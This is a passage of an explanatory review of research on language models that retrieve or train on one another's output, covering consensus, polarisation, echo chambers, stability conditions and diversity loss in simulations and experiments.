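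The mixture models also differ from real language models in memory. A mixture model carries its new weights into the next round, so the effect of its original weights soon fades. A language model that only retrieves starts every round with the same tendencies it got from training. If those tendencies always determine a quarter of its answers and the retrieved posts determine the rest, two models whose tendencies are 90% and 30% "rise" would stay 15 points apart even if they read the same posts forever. This may be one reason the norm in the experiment was still about 5 after 60 rounds, whereas a gap that shrinks to 1/e of its size each round would be under 1% of its original size after five rounds.

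### Agreeing without losing an answer

The mixture argument predicts consensus, meaning that the models end up with the same weights. They can reach consensus without any answer disappearing, as in the earlier basketball example. The fall in within-model diversity that Wang and colleagues saw in their real models therefore needs a separate explanation.

The companion paper shows how a change in memory can remove answers. In its system, each mixture model has a small, fixed-size private memory instead of a growing shared pool. A new text replaces the stored text that is least like it. If a memory holds three "rise" texts and two "crash" texts, another "rise" text will replace a "crash" text, leaving four "rise" texts and one "crash" text.

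Replacing the least similar text favours the majority. Suppose a model has five texts in memory, three saying "rise" and two saying "crash". It reads only its own answers and picks "rise" as often as "rise" appears in the memory. The memory then has about a 69% chance of filling up with "rise" texts rather than "crash" texts, compared with 60% if each new text replaced a random one. One answer takes over the memory either way, but this happens faster when the least similar text is replaced.

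Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues prove that a simplified version with two components eventually polarises, which means that every model puts nearly all its weight on one component. This component can differ between models. Some could nearly always answer "rise" and others "crash", so each model's answers would hardly vary even though the models still disagreed. The proof shows only that polarisation has some minimum chance of happening within a fixed number of steps. That chance could be very small, so the proof gives little information about how long polarisation takes.

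They compare their system with a 2024 experiment by McGuinness and colleagues that used real language models. Thirty copies of a small Llama 2 model each had a private set of sentences about flowers. The researchers repeatedly asked them which flower was the prettiest, and the copies exchanged answers and updated their memories. In one run, only two favourite flowers were left after about 22 rounds, and individual copies kept switching between them. In longer runs, all the copies settled on one flower. The mixture models also converged within 200 rounds in all 50 runs of one test.

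Convergence can thus leave every answer available or only one, depending partly on how old text drops out of the pool. The pool in *LLM Web Dynamics* keeps everything, but a search engine that shows ten results acts more like a pool with a small memory.

Wang and colleagues regard convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, which seems right because its value depends on what the models converge to. When the pool corrects one model's mistaken belief about Bitcoin, the distance between the models falls and the answers improve, but the distance may fall just as much when the pool contains a popular error. Both outcomes appear in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), in which groups of six copies of a small Qwen model discussed multiple-choice exam questions. When the copies gave their reasons before their answers, they could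 agree more often, including on the right answer, but the discussion could also entrench wrong answers.

### How much came from reading each other?

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no control with a fixed human pool. In such a control, the three models would read random halves of the same 20 posts every round and add nothing. Nothing would carry over between rounds, so the distance between the models should stay roughly level. That level would be the distance between models that have all read the same human writing, and only a fall below it could come from the generated posts. Druck and Smith ran a comparable check for their own simulations, in which the answers did not collapse.

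A fixed pool would not be enough, however, because each model also read more posts over time, from ten in the first round to nearly 100 in the last. Small random samples differ from one another more than large ones do. If a model gives all 40 answers after reading the same half of the pool, the part of the distance caused by reading different posts would shrink by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, even if people had written every new post. The models' different habits probably also contributed to the original distance, so this factor can't be compared directly with the fourfold fall, but larger samples could explain some of the fall. To rule this out, a second control would need to add human posts at the same rate.

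The variety of the human posts matters too. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compares the claims that 27 models make on 155 topics and finds a strong correlation between the variety of the sources a model retrieves and the variety of its answers. Twenty posts on one subject may have been a narrow starting pool. A larger and more varied pool might have made each model's answers more varied, even while the models converged.

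Different models can also change in the same direction without any contact with each other. Kong and colleagues studied long conversations in groups that each contained copies of only one model, yet all four models they compared moved from making statements towards asking questions. On other measures, the models diverged. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V3 shifted towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 shifted towards individualist language. A fall in the distance between models over time is therefore not enough to show that one influenced another.

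The remaining limits affect how far the result applies to the web. The experiment used only one question, about Bitcoin's prospects, and models may shift more on that than on a question where they have firm opinions. The models read posts at random, whereas a search engine would favour some pages and show many users the same ones. No human posts were added after the start that could have moved the models back towards human opinion. On the other hand, all 20 original posts stayed available throughout, and each model read about half of them every round, whereas a real search might show none of them.

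### Tests with other models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of *LLM Web Dynamics* with newer models. Several other experiments address parts of the question but mostly use conversations instead of a shared pool.

In the simplest setup, two different models read only each other's text. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, gave an opening sentence to a Mistral model, passed its continuation to a Llama 2 model, and let the two take turns. They used 50 opening sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers. In 35 of the 50 runs, the models fell into repetition within 25 turns each. One run that began with train stations at night ended in a list of local places the writer likes to go, such as the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. Once a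 loop like this started, both models usually kept it going.

In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, the two models became alike and lost variety at the same time. But both were base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions and often get stuck in loops when they continue their own text. Maiti and colleagues did not run each model alone for comparison, so it isn't clear that having two models made any difference.

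Kong and colleagues studied a setup closer to current chatbots. Their models include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and each participant in a conversation has a searchable memory of past exchanges. In one test, they replaced three copies of the same model with one copy each of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. Over 200 rounds, this did not reliably make the conversations more varied. But they measured the text of all three participants together, so the result doesn't show whether the models became more like each other.

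Mixing models did increase diversity in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where groups of models discussed research topics and wrote proposals. The study used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of texts. Groups combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude scored 3.40, compared with 2.87 for groups of GPT-5.1 alone and about 2.75 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The two findings may be compatible. Models from different companies start with different habits, so a mixed group can produce more varied proposals even if its members become more alike during the discussion. A score for the finished proposals can't show whether they did. Kong and colleagues' conversations also ran much longer and had no set task.

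Another test by Kong and colleagues shows that a model can stay recognisable while its text narrows. They trained a classifier to recognise five models from their writing in 200-round conversations, then applied it to separate conversations of 1,000 rounds. It gave the correct model an average probability of 96.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra's text and 99.4% for Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with 20% for guessing. Over the same 1,000 rounds, the effective number of topics in each ten-round stretch, averaged over the five models, fell from about 2.4 to 1.6. However, each model had talked only with copies of itself. The same classifier could show whether the models would still be recognisable after 1,000 rounds of reading one another.

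Current models can reach complete agreement when the task rewards it. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) uses a naming game, in which a population settles on a shared label through repeated interactions. The populations mixed models of different sizes, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and each model began with a memory full of its own label. In the example trials, one for each of seven model families, all 24 participants ended up with the largest model's label. The mixture argument, which gives every model equal influence, would predict a blend of the starting labels. But a naming game rewards settling on one arbitrary label, and models answering a question about Bitcoin don't need to agree.

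## Does it matter which model reads which?

In simulations it does. When all the models can read each other's text, they tend to become more alike, though they don't always settle on one answer. When each model reads only models that already resemble it, separate groups can form and last. The shared-pool experiment could not have shown such groups, because its three models all drew on the same posts.

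### A map of models and databases

*Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues, 2024) describes these networks with an interaction graph that includes both models and databases. An arrow from a database to a model means the model retrieves from the database or trains on it. An arrow from a model to a database means the model's output can change what the database contains. For example, Grok writes Grokipedia and ChatGPT retrieves it, so one arrow runs from Grok to Grokipedia and another from Grokipedia to ChatGPT.

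To follow the models over time, Helm and colleagues ask all of them the same set of questions and embed the answers. To get the distance between two models, they take the distance between the two answers to each question, square these distances, add them up and take the square root. If the answers to three questions are 1, 2 and 2 apart, the models are √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 apart. Helm and colleagues then place all the models on a line so that the gaps match the distances between models as closely as possible. A model's position on the line is its "perspective".

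The perspective depends on the questions asked. In a test with 15 models of three types, the types formed clearer groups when the questions concerned topics the models disagreed about. The method uses one answer per question, so it measures how much the models differ from each other but not how much each model's own answers vary.

The models in the experiments were copies of Pythia, a very small language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on different samples from Yahoo! Answers. In each round, every model sent random questions to one other model and then trained on the answers. Because the models influenced each other through training, the results may not hold for models that only retrieve each other's text.

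### Groups that stop reading each other

In one experiment, Helm and colleagues started with ten models, five trained on questions about society and culture and five on science and mathematics. When any model could question any other, the averages of the two groups stayed close together throughout. When models could question only models in their own group, the gap grew 15-fold on average across four runs.

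Each group probably drifted in its own direction, since the two had no contact that could have pushed them apart or kept them similar. The 15-fold figure also depends on the size of the initial gap, which may have been small because all ten models came from the same base model.

Helm and colleagues didn't test how much contact would keep the groups together. A little could be enough if each model simply reproduces the mix of answers it reads. Suppose one group names Jordan 90% of the time and the other 30%. If a tenth of each group's reading comes from the other group, the shares become 84% and 36% after one round, and the gap halves in about three rounds. If only a hundredth does, the gap halves in about 34 rounds. This calculation assumes that nothing else is driving the groups apart, but the models in the experiment were drifting.

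In another experiment, 25 models could all question each other, but they didn't reach full agreement either. They moved back and forth between three perspectives, possibly because each model trained on only one partner's answers per round, so a single exchange could change its position a lot. In a second version, Helm and colleagues let each model question only its nearest neighbour on the line after round 21, and the models then stayed in separate clusters.

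### One model that the others can't influence

Helm and colleagues also tested the effect of adding an outside model to the network. Five models trained on society and culture queried each other as usual, but every second round some of them instead queried a sixth model, trained on science and mathematics, which learned nothing from them. The other models could still query the ones that had just queried the sixth.

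When two of the five models were exposed in this way, the other three also moved, and by round 20 their average was closer to the outsider's perspective than to their own starting point. When all five were exposed, the group quickly moved to the outsider's perspective. When only one was exposed, the group's distance from the outsider stayed roughly level. The contact probably still had an effect, because the distance grew when no model was exposed. When the outsider appeared only every fifth or tenth round, the group had time to recover.

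A widely cited machine-written source such as Grokipedia could have a similar influence on chatbots. But the exposed models received only the outsider's text in those rounds, while a chatbot usually reads such a source alongside other pages.

### The same test without retraining

The flower experiment described earlier was a similar test using retrieval alone. Its 30 copies of one model differed only in their stored sentences (McGuinness, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*).

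McGuinness and colleagues varied two settings. One was how many neighbours a copy could hear from, where its neighbours were the copies whose latest answers were most similar to its own. The other was how often a copy received its own answer back instead of a neighbour's. They ran each combination from eight random starts for 80 rounds:

| Neighbours within reach | Usual result after 80 rounds |
|---|---|
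| Few | Several stable groups, each with its own flower |
| About half of the copies | One flower, if copies rarely got their own answers back |
| Nearly all of the copies | Often several groups, with copies switching between them or one group absorbing the rest |

The copies took longer to agree when they got their own answers back more often, especially when they could receive answers from nearly all the others. Self-authored references can therefore keep models different. If a chatbot mostly retrieved its own articles, its output might become less varied, as in Druck and Smith's simulations, but it would also be less likely to pick up other chatbots' answers.

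The last row of the table is surprising, since wider contact ought to help the copies agree. The mixture models of Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues formed fewer groups when each model was connected to more neighbours. The copies may have needed more time, since they did settle on one flower in the longer runs mentioned earlier.

### When a split can last

Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues also calculate how long a split between two groups can last. They assume that each group has more members than the number of neighbours a model can reach. If every model reaches five neighbours, the members of a group of six reach no one outside it, because each member's five nearest neighbours are the other members. In a group of five, each member has only four others to reach, so its fifth neighbour is an outsider.

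This condition may explain why half was the turning point in the flower experiment. If 30 models split into two groups, the smaller has at most 15 members, so each member has at most 14 others in its group. A model in the smaller group that can reach 15 or more neighbours will therefore always have at least one from the other group. With 14 or fewer neighbours per model, the two groups can be sealed off from each other.

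Even a sealed group can break up if its members produce unusual texts. In the earlier Bitcoin example, "rise" and "crash" are bell curves of width σ. If each post has probability η of landing within 0.5 of its own curve's centre, the split lasts through s updates with probability at least about η^s.

| Spread σ | Chance that one post stays near its centre | Guaranteed chance that the split survives about 204 updates |
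|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | about one in a billion |

These chances are minimums, and the real ones could be much higher for the larger spreads, because a single stray post needn't end the split. But no split in this model is permanent, since a long enough run of unusual posts can move any member to the other side.

Clearly distinct answers help a split last when the groups of models can't read each other, but shorten it when every model can read every other. In simulations without limits on contact, the mixture models reached a single answer sooner when the possible answers were further apart, up to the point where the answers hardly overlapped.

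### Echo chambers

Researchers who use language models to imitate people on social media often find lasting disagreement. In *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025) let models update their opinions and choose whom to connect with. The models formed echo chambers, clusters in which members mostly hear opinions like their own. Gu and colleagues compared the results with real Twitter data.

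Polarisation among models can depend on which beliefs they are shown. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeats an earlier echo-chamber experiment in which models mostly saw neighbours with similar beliefs. As in the original, the models became more polarised overall while agreeing more with their neighbours. When the researchers showed them neighbours with opposing beliefs instead, polarisation ended up much lower.

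Other studies have found both consensus and polarisation. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of models drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. It also cites work by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of models formed their own networks and became polarised.

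Older mathematical models of opinion help explain why both can happen. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that simple rules can lead to consensus, clusters or fragmentation, depending on how much disagreement the participants tolerate. For example, four people might hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and meet in pairs, settling on the midpoint only if they are less than 0.3 apart. The first two settle on 0.1 and the last two on 0.9. The two pairs are then 0.8 apart, so they never compromise with each other. If people compromised however far apart they were, all four would eventually agree.

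People arguing on Twitter may have a low tolerance for disagreement, but it is less clear that chatbots do. Helm and colleagues point out that researchers often create differences between models by writing an opinion into each one's instructions. A chatbot answering a question about basketball normally isn't told to hold an opinion or to distrust pages that disagree with it. The echo-chamber experiments are therefore better evidence of the possible effects of selective reading than of how commercial chatbots will behave.

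### Closed conversations

The conversation experiments by Kong and colleagues are close to the opposite case, because in the standard setup each message meant for others normally goes to both other copies. The narrow range of meaning described earlier persisted across ten models and 73 conditions. In the 1,000-round runs, the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

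Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to make the conversations range more widely. The table shows the effect of five of them on how far a conversation moved from its own opening and how far apart separate conversations were at the same stage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Change | Models | From the opening | Between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models instead of copies | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 | −0.01 | −0.09* |
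| Unrelated text added every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Penalty for repeating recent content | Llama 3 | −0.03 | −0.11* |
| Weaker tendency to agree with others | Llama 3 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Training that rewards variety | Qwen | +0.09 | +0.26* |

The models rewarded for variety produced mostly nonsense that differed from run to run, although the results look like a success. The first figure for those runs uses rounds 11 to 20 as the opening, to leave out a large early jump. Raising the temperature to 2 also produced nonsense. It multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36 compared with a temperature of zero, while the average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The unrelated text moved the conversations only briefly, and using five copies instead of three didn't reliably help either.

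Most of these tests had only three conversations per model and condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect. For example, when Kong and colleagues moved Phi-4 to AutoGen, a framework with a different way of choosing who speaks next, the distance from the opening rose by 0.20. This increase was about as large as the average distance in the 1,000-round runs, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The distance changed less for the other three models, and for one of them it fell slightly.

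Separate conversations between copies of one model also act as groups that never read each other. Kong and colleagues sorted the text of each model's three long conversations into clusters. A passage's cluster depended more on which conversation it came from than on how far that conversation had run, but the cluster centres were only 0.16 apart on average. So isolated groups often settled in different but nearby places. The models' weights never changed, which may have limited their drift compared with the retrained models of Helm and colleagues.

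### How this applies to the web

In these experiments, the researchers' rules determine which model reads which. On the web, search ranking largely determines this, and it mainly matches pages to the question rather than to the chatbot's existing answer. Two chatbots that disagree about the best basketball player can therefore get the same pages, which should make it harder for chatbots to split into groups that read only their own members' text.

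Some separation is still possible. A website can block one company's crawler and allow another's, and chatbots may use different search engines or mostly read pages in different languages. A chatbot's search query could also narrow what it finds. If it searches for "why Jordan is the greatest player" instead of "greatest basketball player", it will probably get more pages that favour Jordan. None of these studies measures how much these factors separate commercial chatbots.

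The closed conversations also differ from the web because each copy sees recent messages and retrieves older ones from the same conversation, so a habit can keep reinforcing itself. A chatbot answering a new user's question usually starts without that history. The flower experiment is closer to the web in this respect, because the copies influenced each other only through stored sentences.

The conversations also had no relevant outside documents. Every 30 rounds, Kong and colleagues added text that was deliberately unrelated and never entered the models' long-term memory. A new article about basketball might have a more lasting effect, because it would be directly relevant to the question and could stay in the search results for years.

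## What changes when models also train on each other's text?

What a model learns from other models' text in training stays in its weights, unlike text it retrieves. However, developers usually keep training on their own data too, which can stop their models from becoming identical. In the simplest mathematical models, language models move part of the way towards each other and then stop.

### Two models that meet partway

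Suppose two developers have each collected articles about Bitcoin. On a scale of optimism, one developer's articles average 0 and the other's average 10. Each trains a model on these articles, and both models post equal amounts of text to a shared pool. In every later generation, each developer trains on a mix of their own articles and text from the pool. If a is the generated share of the mix, r is the average of the developer's own articles and m is the average of the two models' current text, then

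new value = (1 − a) × r + a × m.

With a = 0.5, the models move to 2.5 and 7.5. Their average is still 5, so the next generation has the same values. The models stay half as far apart as the articles they started from.

This result is also stable. If an error makes both models 1 point too optimistic, half of it remains after one generation and a quarter after two. If the developers stopped using their own articles (a = 1), both models would jump to 5, and a later error of 1 point would never fade.

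The outcome also depends on whose text each model trains on. Suppose each model trains on the other's text instead of the average of both. The values then go to 5 and 5, then 2.5 and 7.5, then 3.75 and 6.25, and eventually settle at about 3.3 and 6.7. Comparing the models after only one generation would wrongly suggest that they had fully converged. Wei and colleagues use this version to show that models can settle at different values than they would alone.

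As in the earlier basketball example, each model's own answers can become more varied even as the models become more alike.

### Learning from data a model never saw

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, the published version of the study described earlier, separate three kinds of training data. Public data is human text that all developers use, private data is human text that only one developer has, and generated data comes from all the models' latest versions. They analyse models that predict a number by linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model but allows exact formulas. If θ_t lists the weights of all the models in generation t, then

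θ_t = P × (estimates from the real data) + Q × θ_{t−1} + noise.

The matrix P determines how much the models learn from real data, and Q how much they learn from the previous generation of models. Vu and colleagues trace each dataset's influence with a third matrix, M_t = P + Q × M_{t−1}, which has a row for each model and a column for each dataset. At the start, one developer's private data has no influence on another developer's model. After a generation of training on the shared pool, it usually has some, even though nobody shared the dataset itself. If all the rows become identical, the models have the same expected weights.

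The process settles if the spectral radius of Q, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each generation, is below 1. In the first Bitcoin example it is 0.5. Vu and colleagues prove that it is below 1 whenever some real data remains in the mix and the generated examples cover roughly the same inputs as the real ones. Without real data, random errors keep accumulating.

A model can gain from training on another model's text. Suppose a pear has 100 calories. Model B has private data about pears and starts with an estimate of 100, while model A has none and starts with an estimate of 0. Both post their estimates to a shared pool, and half of the training data is generated. The pool's average is 50, so A, which has no other information about pears, moves to 50. B moves to 75, halfway between its own data and the pool. In the next generation, A moves to 62.5 and B to about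 81. Both eventually reach 100. A learns the right value from data it never saw, but B is less accurate for a while. If the developers had stopped using real data after the start, both models would have moved to 50 and stayed there.

### Three small language models

To test this with language models, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small model from Meta, rather than training models from scratch, which would have cost too much. One copy's private data was science exam questions, another's was school maths problems, and the third's was grade-school science questions. The public data was BookCorpus, a collection of books.

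Each model trained on 12,500 examples per generation for 15 generations. The table shows the results when the real data was half private and half public. The numbers are losses, and a lower loss is better because it means the model gives the correct answer more probability. A loss of 3.1 means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 4.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%.

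| Test questions | Model's private data | Start | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam | Science exam | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Science exam | Maths | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Science exam | Grade-school science | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Maths | Science exam | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Maths | Maths | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Maths | Grade-school science | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
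| Grade-school science | Science exam | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Grade-school science | Maths | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Grade-school science | Grade-school science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

When half of the training data was generated, the two science models became almost as good at maths as the maths model, which stayed as good as before. The gap between the best and worst models on maths problems shrank from 1.3 to 0.2, whereas it grew to 1.8 without generated data. Training only on generated data also closed the gap, but partly because the maths model got worse at maths. Larger Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern.

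These gains may be larger than they would be on the web. To produce the generated data, Vu and colleagues prompted each model with text from its own private dataset, so the pool contained many maths completions of the kind the test measured. A company with a private set of maths problems wouldn't normally publish thousands of answers to them.

Models with similar losses can also give different answers. Vu and colleagues compared the outputs of two Llama models by measuring the similarity of their embeddings (1 is the maximum). On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 over 15 generations when half the data was generated, but fell to 0.70 when none was. On the book passages, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with half generated data and to 0.59 with none. Both models trained on the books, so most of the increase on the book passages probably came from shared human text.

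### When a network settles

Vu and colleagues assume all the models contribute equally to one pool, while Wei and colleagues allow any interaction graph. The weight w_ij is the share of model i's generated data that comes from model j, and λ is the weight of generated data relative to real data. Half of the training data is generated when λ is 1, and 80% when λ is 4.

Each model i also has an amplification factor β_i, an upper bound on how strongly retraining can magnify a disturbance in the generated data it receives. Wei and colleagues multiply each weight w_ij by β_i to get a matrix D. If the spectral radius of D is below 1, the network returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. The theorem assumes that a resting point exists, and it doesn't cover large disturbances.

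In one of their examples, which has four models, an error in model C's output counts 1.8 times for any model that trains on it, while errors in the other models' outputs count once. If each model trains on half real data and half its own output, an error in C shrinks to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 of its size each generation. If more than about 56% of the data is generated, C's errors grow.

Now suppose that all four models share one pool equally. Their average sensitivity is 1.2, so when half the data is generated, an error shrinks to 0.6 of its size each generation. The steadier models dilute C's errors, and the network remains stable until about 83% of the data is generated. At 90%, the factor is 1.08 and all four models become unstable, whereas in isolation only C would. A shared pool can therefore stabilize a model that would be unstable alone, but when too much of the data is generated, it spreads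 that model's errors to the others.

A network that fails the condition on D may still settle. For this shared pool, the condition guarantees stability only up to 56% generated data, because it treats every link as if it were as sensitive as the links from C.

### Loops within the network

An error can return to the model that made it by travelling around a cycle in the graph. Suppose model A has an amplification factor of 1.5 and gets 80% of its generated data from B, while B has a factor of 0.5 and gets 90% of its generated data from A. The link into A multiplies an error by 1.2, and the link into B multiplies it by 0.45. After a full trip, which takes two generations, 54% of the error remains, an average of about 73% per generation. Wei and colleagues call this average the cycle gain. A link that magnifies errors can be harmless if another link in the same cycle shrinks them enough.

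The length of a cycle doesn't by itself affect its gain. If every link multiplies an error by 0.9, the gain is 0.9 whether the cycle has two models or ten. The spectral radius of D is never smaller than the largest cycle gain, so the system fails the stability test if any cycle has a gain of 1 or more.

In densely connected networks, many weak cycles can add up to a large spectral radius. In Wei and colleagues' four-model example, when half the data in the shared pool is generated, no single cycle has a gain above 0.225, but the spectral radius of D is 0.9. This contradicts, for such networks, their claim that the strongest cycle mainly determines the spectral radius. A regulator or company that looked only for one dangerous loop between two models could miss this combined effect.

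### How much difference remains

By diversity, Wei and colleagues mean the between-model part of the squared-distance measure described earlier. If influence between any two models is equal in both directions, λ is the same for all of them, and each model reproduces its training mix without error, then

output diversity ≤ data diversity / (1 + λμ)².

The number μ measures how well connected the graph is. It is 1 for models that all draw equally on one pool and 0 for groups with no contact at all. (Formally, it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the identity matrix minus the matrix of weights.)

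With λ = 1 and four fully mixed models, at most a quarter of the diversity remains. This matches the first Bitcoin example, because halving a distance reduces its square to a quarter. For weakly linked groups with μ = 0.1, at most 1/1.1², or about 83%, remains. One graph with μ = 0.1 has two pairs of models. Each model gets 95% of its generated data from its own pair (including itself) and 5% from the other pair.

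Suppose one pair of models has real data with values of 0 and 2, and the other pair has values of 8 and 10. The table compares where the four models settle if half of their training data is generated.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All four share one pool | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Two weakly linked pairs | 0.9 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 9.1 |

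In both cases, the gap within each pair falls from 2 to 1. The gap between the pairs' averages falls from 8 to 4 with one pool, but only to about 7.3 with weak links. Weak links thus preserve most of the difference between groups while the members of each group become more alike.

More generated data makes even weak links matter:

| Generated share of training data | λ | Most diversity that can remain, fully mixed | Most that can remain, μ = 0.1 |
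|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | 1 | 25% | 83% |
| 80% | 4 | 4% | 51% |
| 90% | 9 | 1% | 28% |

The assumption of equal influence in both directions probably doesn't hold on the web, where a popular chatbot's text is far more common than a small company's. Suppose that in the first Bitcoin example, the model with data at 10 gets half of its training data from the model with data at 0, which trains on none of the other's text. The values settle at 0 and 5. The gap still halves, but the average falls from 5 to 2.5 because only one model has moved. Wei and colleagues prove a more general upper bound on output diversity for unequal graphs like this, but it is always at least twice the data diversity, so it can't show that diversity falls.

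### Tests with image generators

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions on image generators, so their results are not direct evidence about language. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and four generators of two common types. In each round, every generator produced 10,000 images, then trained on a mix of real and generated images.

When all four generators had access to every class, more generated data made their images less like real ones in every graph of links between them that was tested. In a separate diversity test, one generator had real images from all ten classes, one had only cats and deer, one had only dogs and frogs, and one had only horses, ships and trucks. The generators' outputs generally became more alike as the share of generated data rose, except when each generator trained in isolation. Of two graphs with the same connections, the one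 with heavier links between models lost diversity faster.

The experiment's support for the prediction about connectivity is less clear. The main text describes one graph, System 4, as less densely connected than two others and reports that it usually lost diversity more slowly than they did, as the theory predicts. But an appendix describes System 4 as fully connected. If the appendix is right, the result goes against the prediction. Wei and colleagues also appear to have run each CIFAR-10 setting only once because of the cost, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

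### When failure looks like diversity

Measured diversity between models can rise because the models are failing in different ways. Suppose 600 people each repeat the earlier die experiment alone. The dice start out identical, but by the end each die shows only one number, with about 100 dice stuck on each of the six. Diversity between the dice has risen from zero to its maximum, even though each die has lost all its variety.

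Wei and colleagues saw something similar with simple generators that produced points in eight clusters. When each generator trained mostly on its own output, diversity between the generators could increase because each one collapsed towards a different part of the space. The results varied a lot between runs. In another graph, an unstable generator passed its errors to the rest, which also raised measured diversity.

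Researchers need to check each model's quality and how varied its answers are, as well as how much the models differ, to tell useful disagreement from failure. Two models that grow more different may have specialised if each still matches its own real data and gives varied answers. Their difference is a sign of damage if each repeats one poor answer.

### A text model and an image model

Models can also train each other when they produce different kinds of content. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) studies a text model that picks hashtags and an image model that draws a picture for each one. The text model then updates its probabilities according to which hashtag probably produced each picture, and the image model learns from its own pictures. Both models are much simpler than real ones. In the simulations, the text model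 chooses among five texts, and each picture is a point in two dimensions.

With the image model frozen, the text model eventually picks only one hashtag, unless the pictures for all hashtags look the same. If it learns from N pictures per update, each update reduces its expected variety by at most a fraction 1/N, the rate in the die example. The loss is slower when the pictures are blurry, because a picture that could belong to any hashtag barely changes the text model's probabilities.

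When the image model also learns, its pictures for each hashtag become more uniform and therefore easier to tell apart. The text model then gets clearer feedback and loses variety at nearly the maximum rate. In the simulations, more frequent image updates made the hashtags collapse faster.

Pictures for rare hashtags also lose variety sooner, because the image model has fewer examples of them. With 1,000 pictures per update, Gao and Li's approximate formula implies that picture variety halves in about 630 updates for a hashtag with a 34% share, but in about 110 for one with a 6% share. As the text model favours the popular hashtag, the rare ones get even fewer pictures. Gao and Li call this a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

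New hashtags and pictures from outside the loop prevented total collapse. In one simulation, one outside picture per 1,000 generated ones kept the variety of pictures above zero. This fits the earlier calculation that a few fresh samples can limit drift when models copy faithfully, but it is little evidence of what happens when models amplify common answers.

### Eight language models drifting together

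The newest test with language models suggests that averaging leaves out something important. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han used eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each generation, the models wrote continuations of short human prompts, and every model then trained on a shared pool of 2,100 of these texts. Each model restarted from its original weights every generation, so only text carried over between generations.

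When the models contributed equally to the pool and it contained no human text, they all changed in the same direction. Over five generations, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Later parts of the texts often became chains of loosely related words, though no model began repeating itself. The models' average never moves in the Bitcoin example, but here all the models moved, so measuring only the distance between them could have missed a large loss of quality.

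Whether the models also converged depends on the embedding used to measure them. In Liu and Han's main embedding, the distance between models showed no lasting fall and stayed far smaller than the distance they had all moved. In another embedding, built to compare meanings, the average distance between models fell from 0.101 to 0.021. The models may have become more alike in content while keeping some differences in style. Resetting the models to their original weights each time could also have helped preserve those differences, much as private data does in the equations.

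When Liu and Han had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, write 90% of the pool, the other models ended up further from Phi-2's text than they did with equal contributions. Simple averaging would predict that the dominant model pulls the others towards itself. The main effect was to slow the drift, leaving the models about two and a half generations behind those in the equal pool after five generations. The drift slowed less or not at all when SmolLM2 or a Qwen model wrote half of the pool instead, so the result depends on which model dominates.

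In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) study concentration by comparing groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models that retrain on their collective output. Liu and Han report that the design divides a fixed body of text among the models, and that collapse was faster when fewer models each received a larger part.

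## How does a network differ from one model trained on itself, or a student trained on a teacher?

A model trained on its own output can lose accuracy and variety, but enough human text usually limits the damage. In a network, the same human text can keep every model stable even as they become more alike. A student model trained on a teacher's output also becomes more like the teacher, but this forms a loop only if the student's text gets back to the teacher.

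### One model trained on its own output

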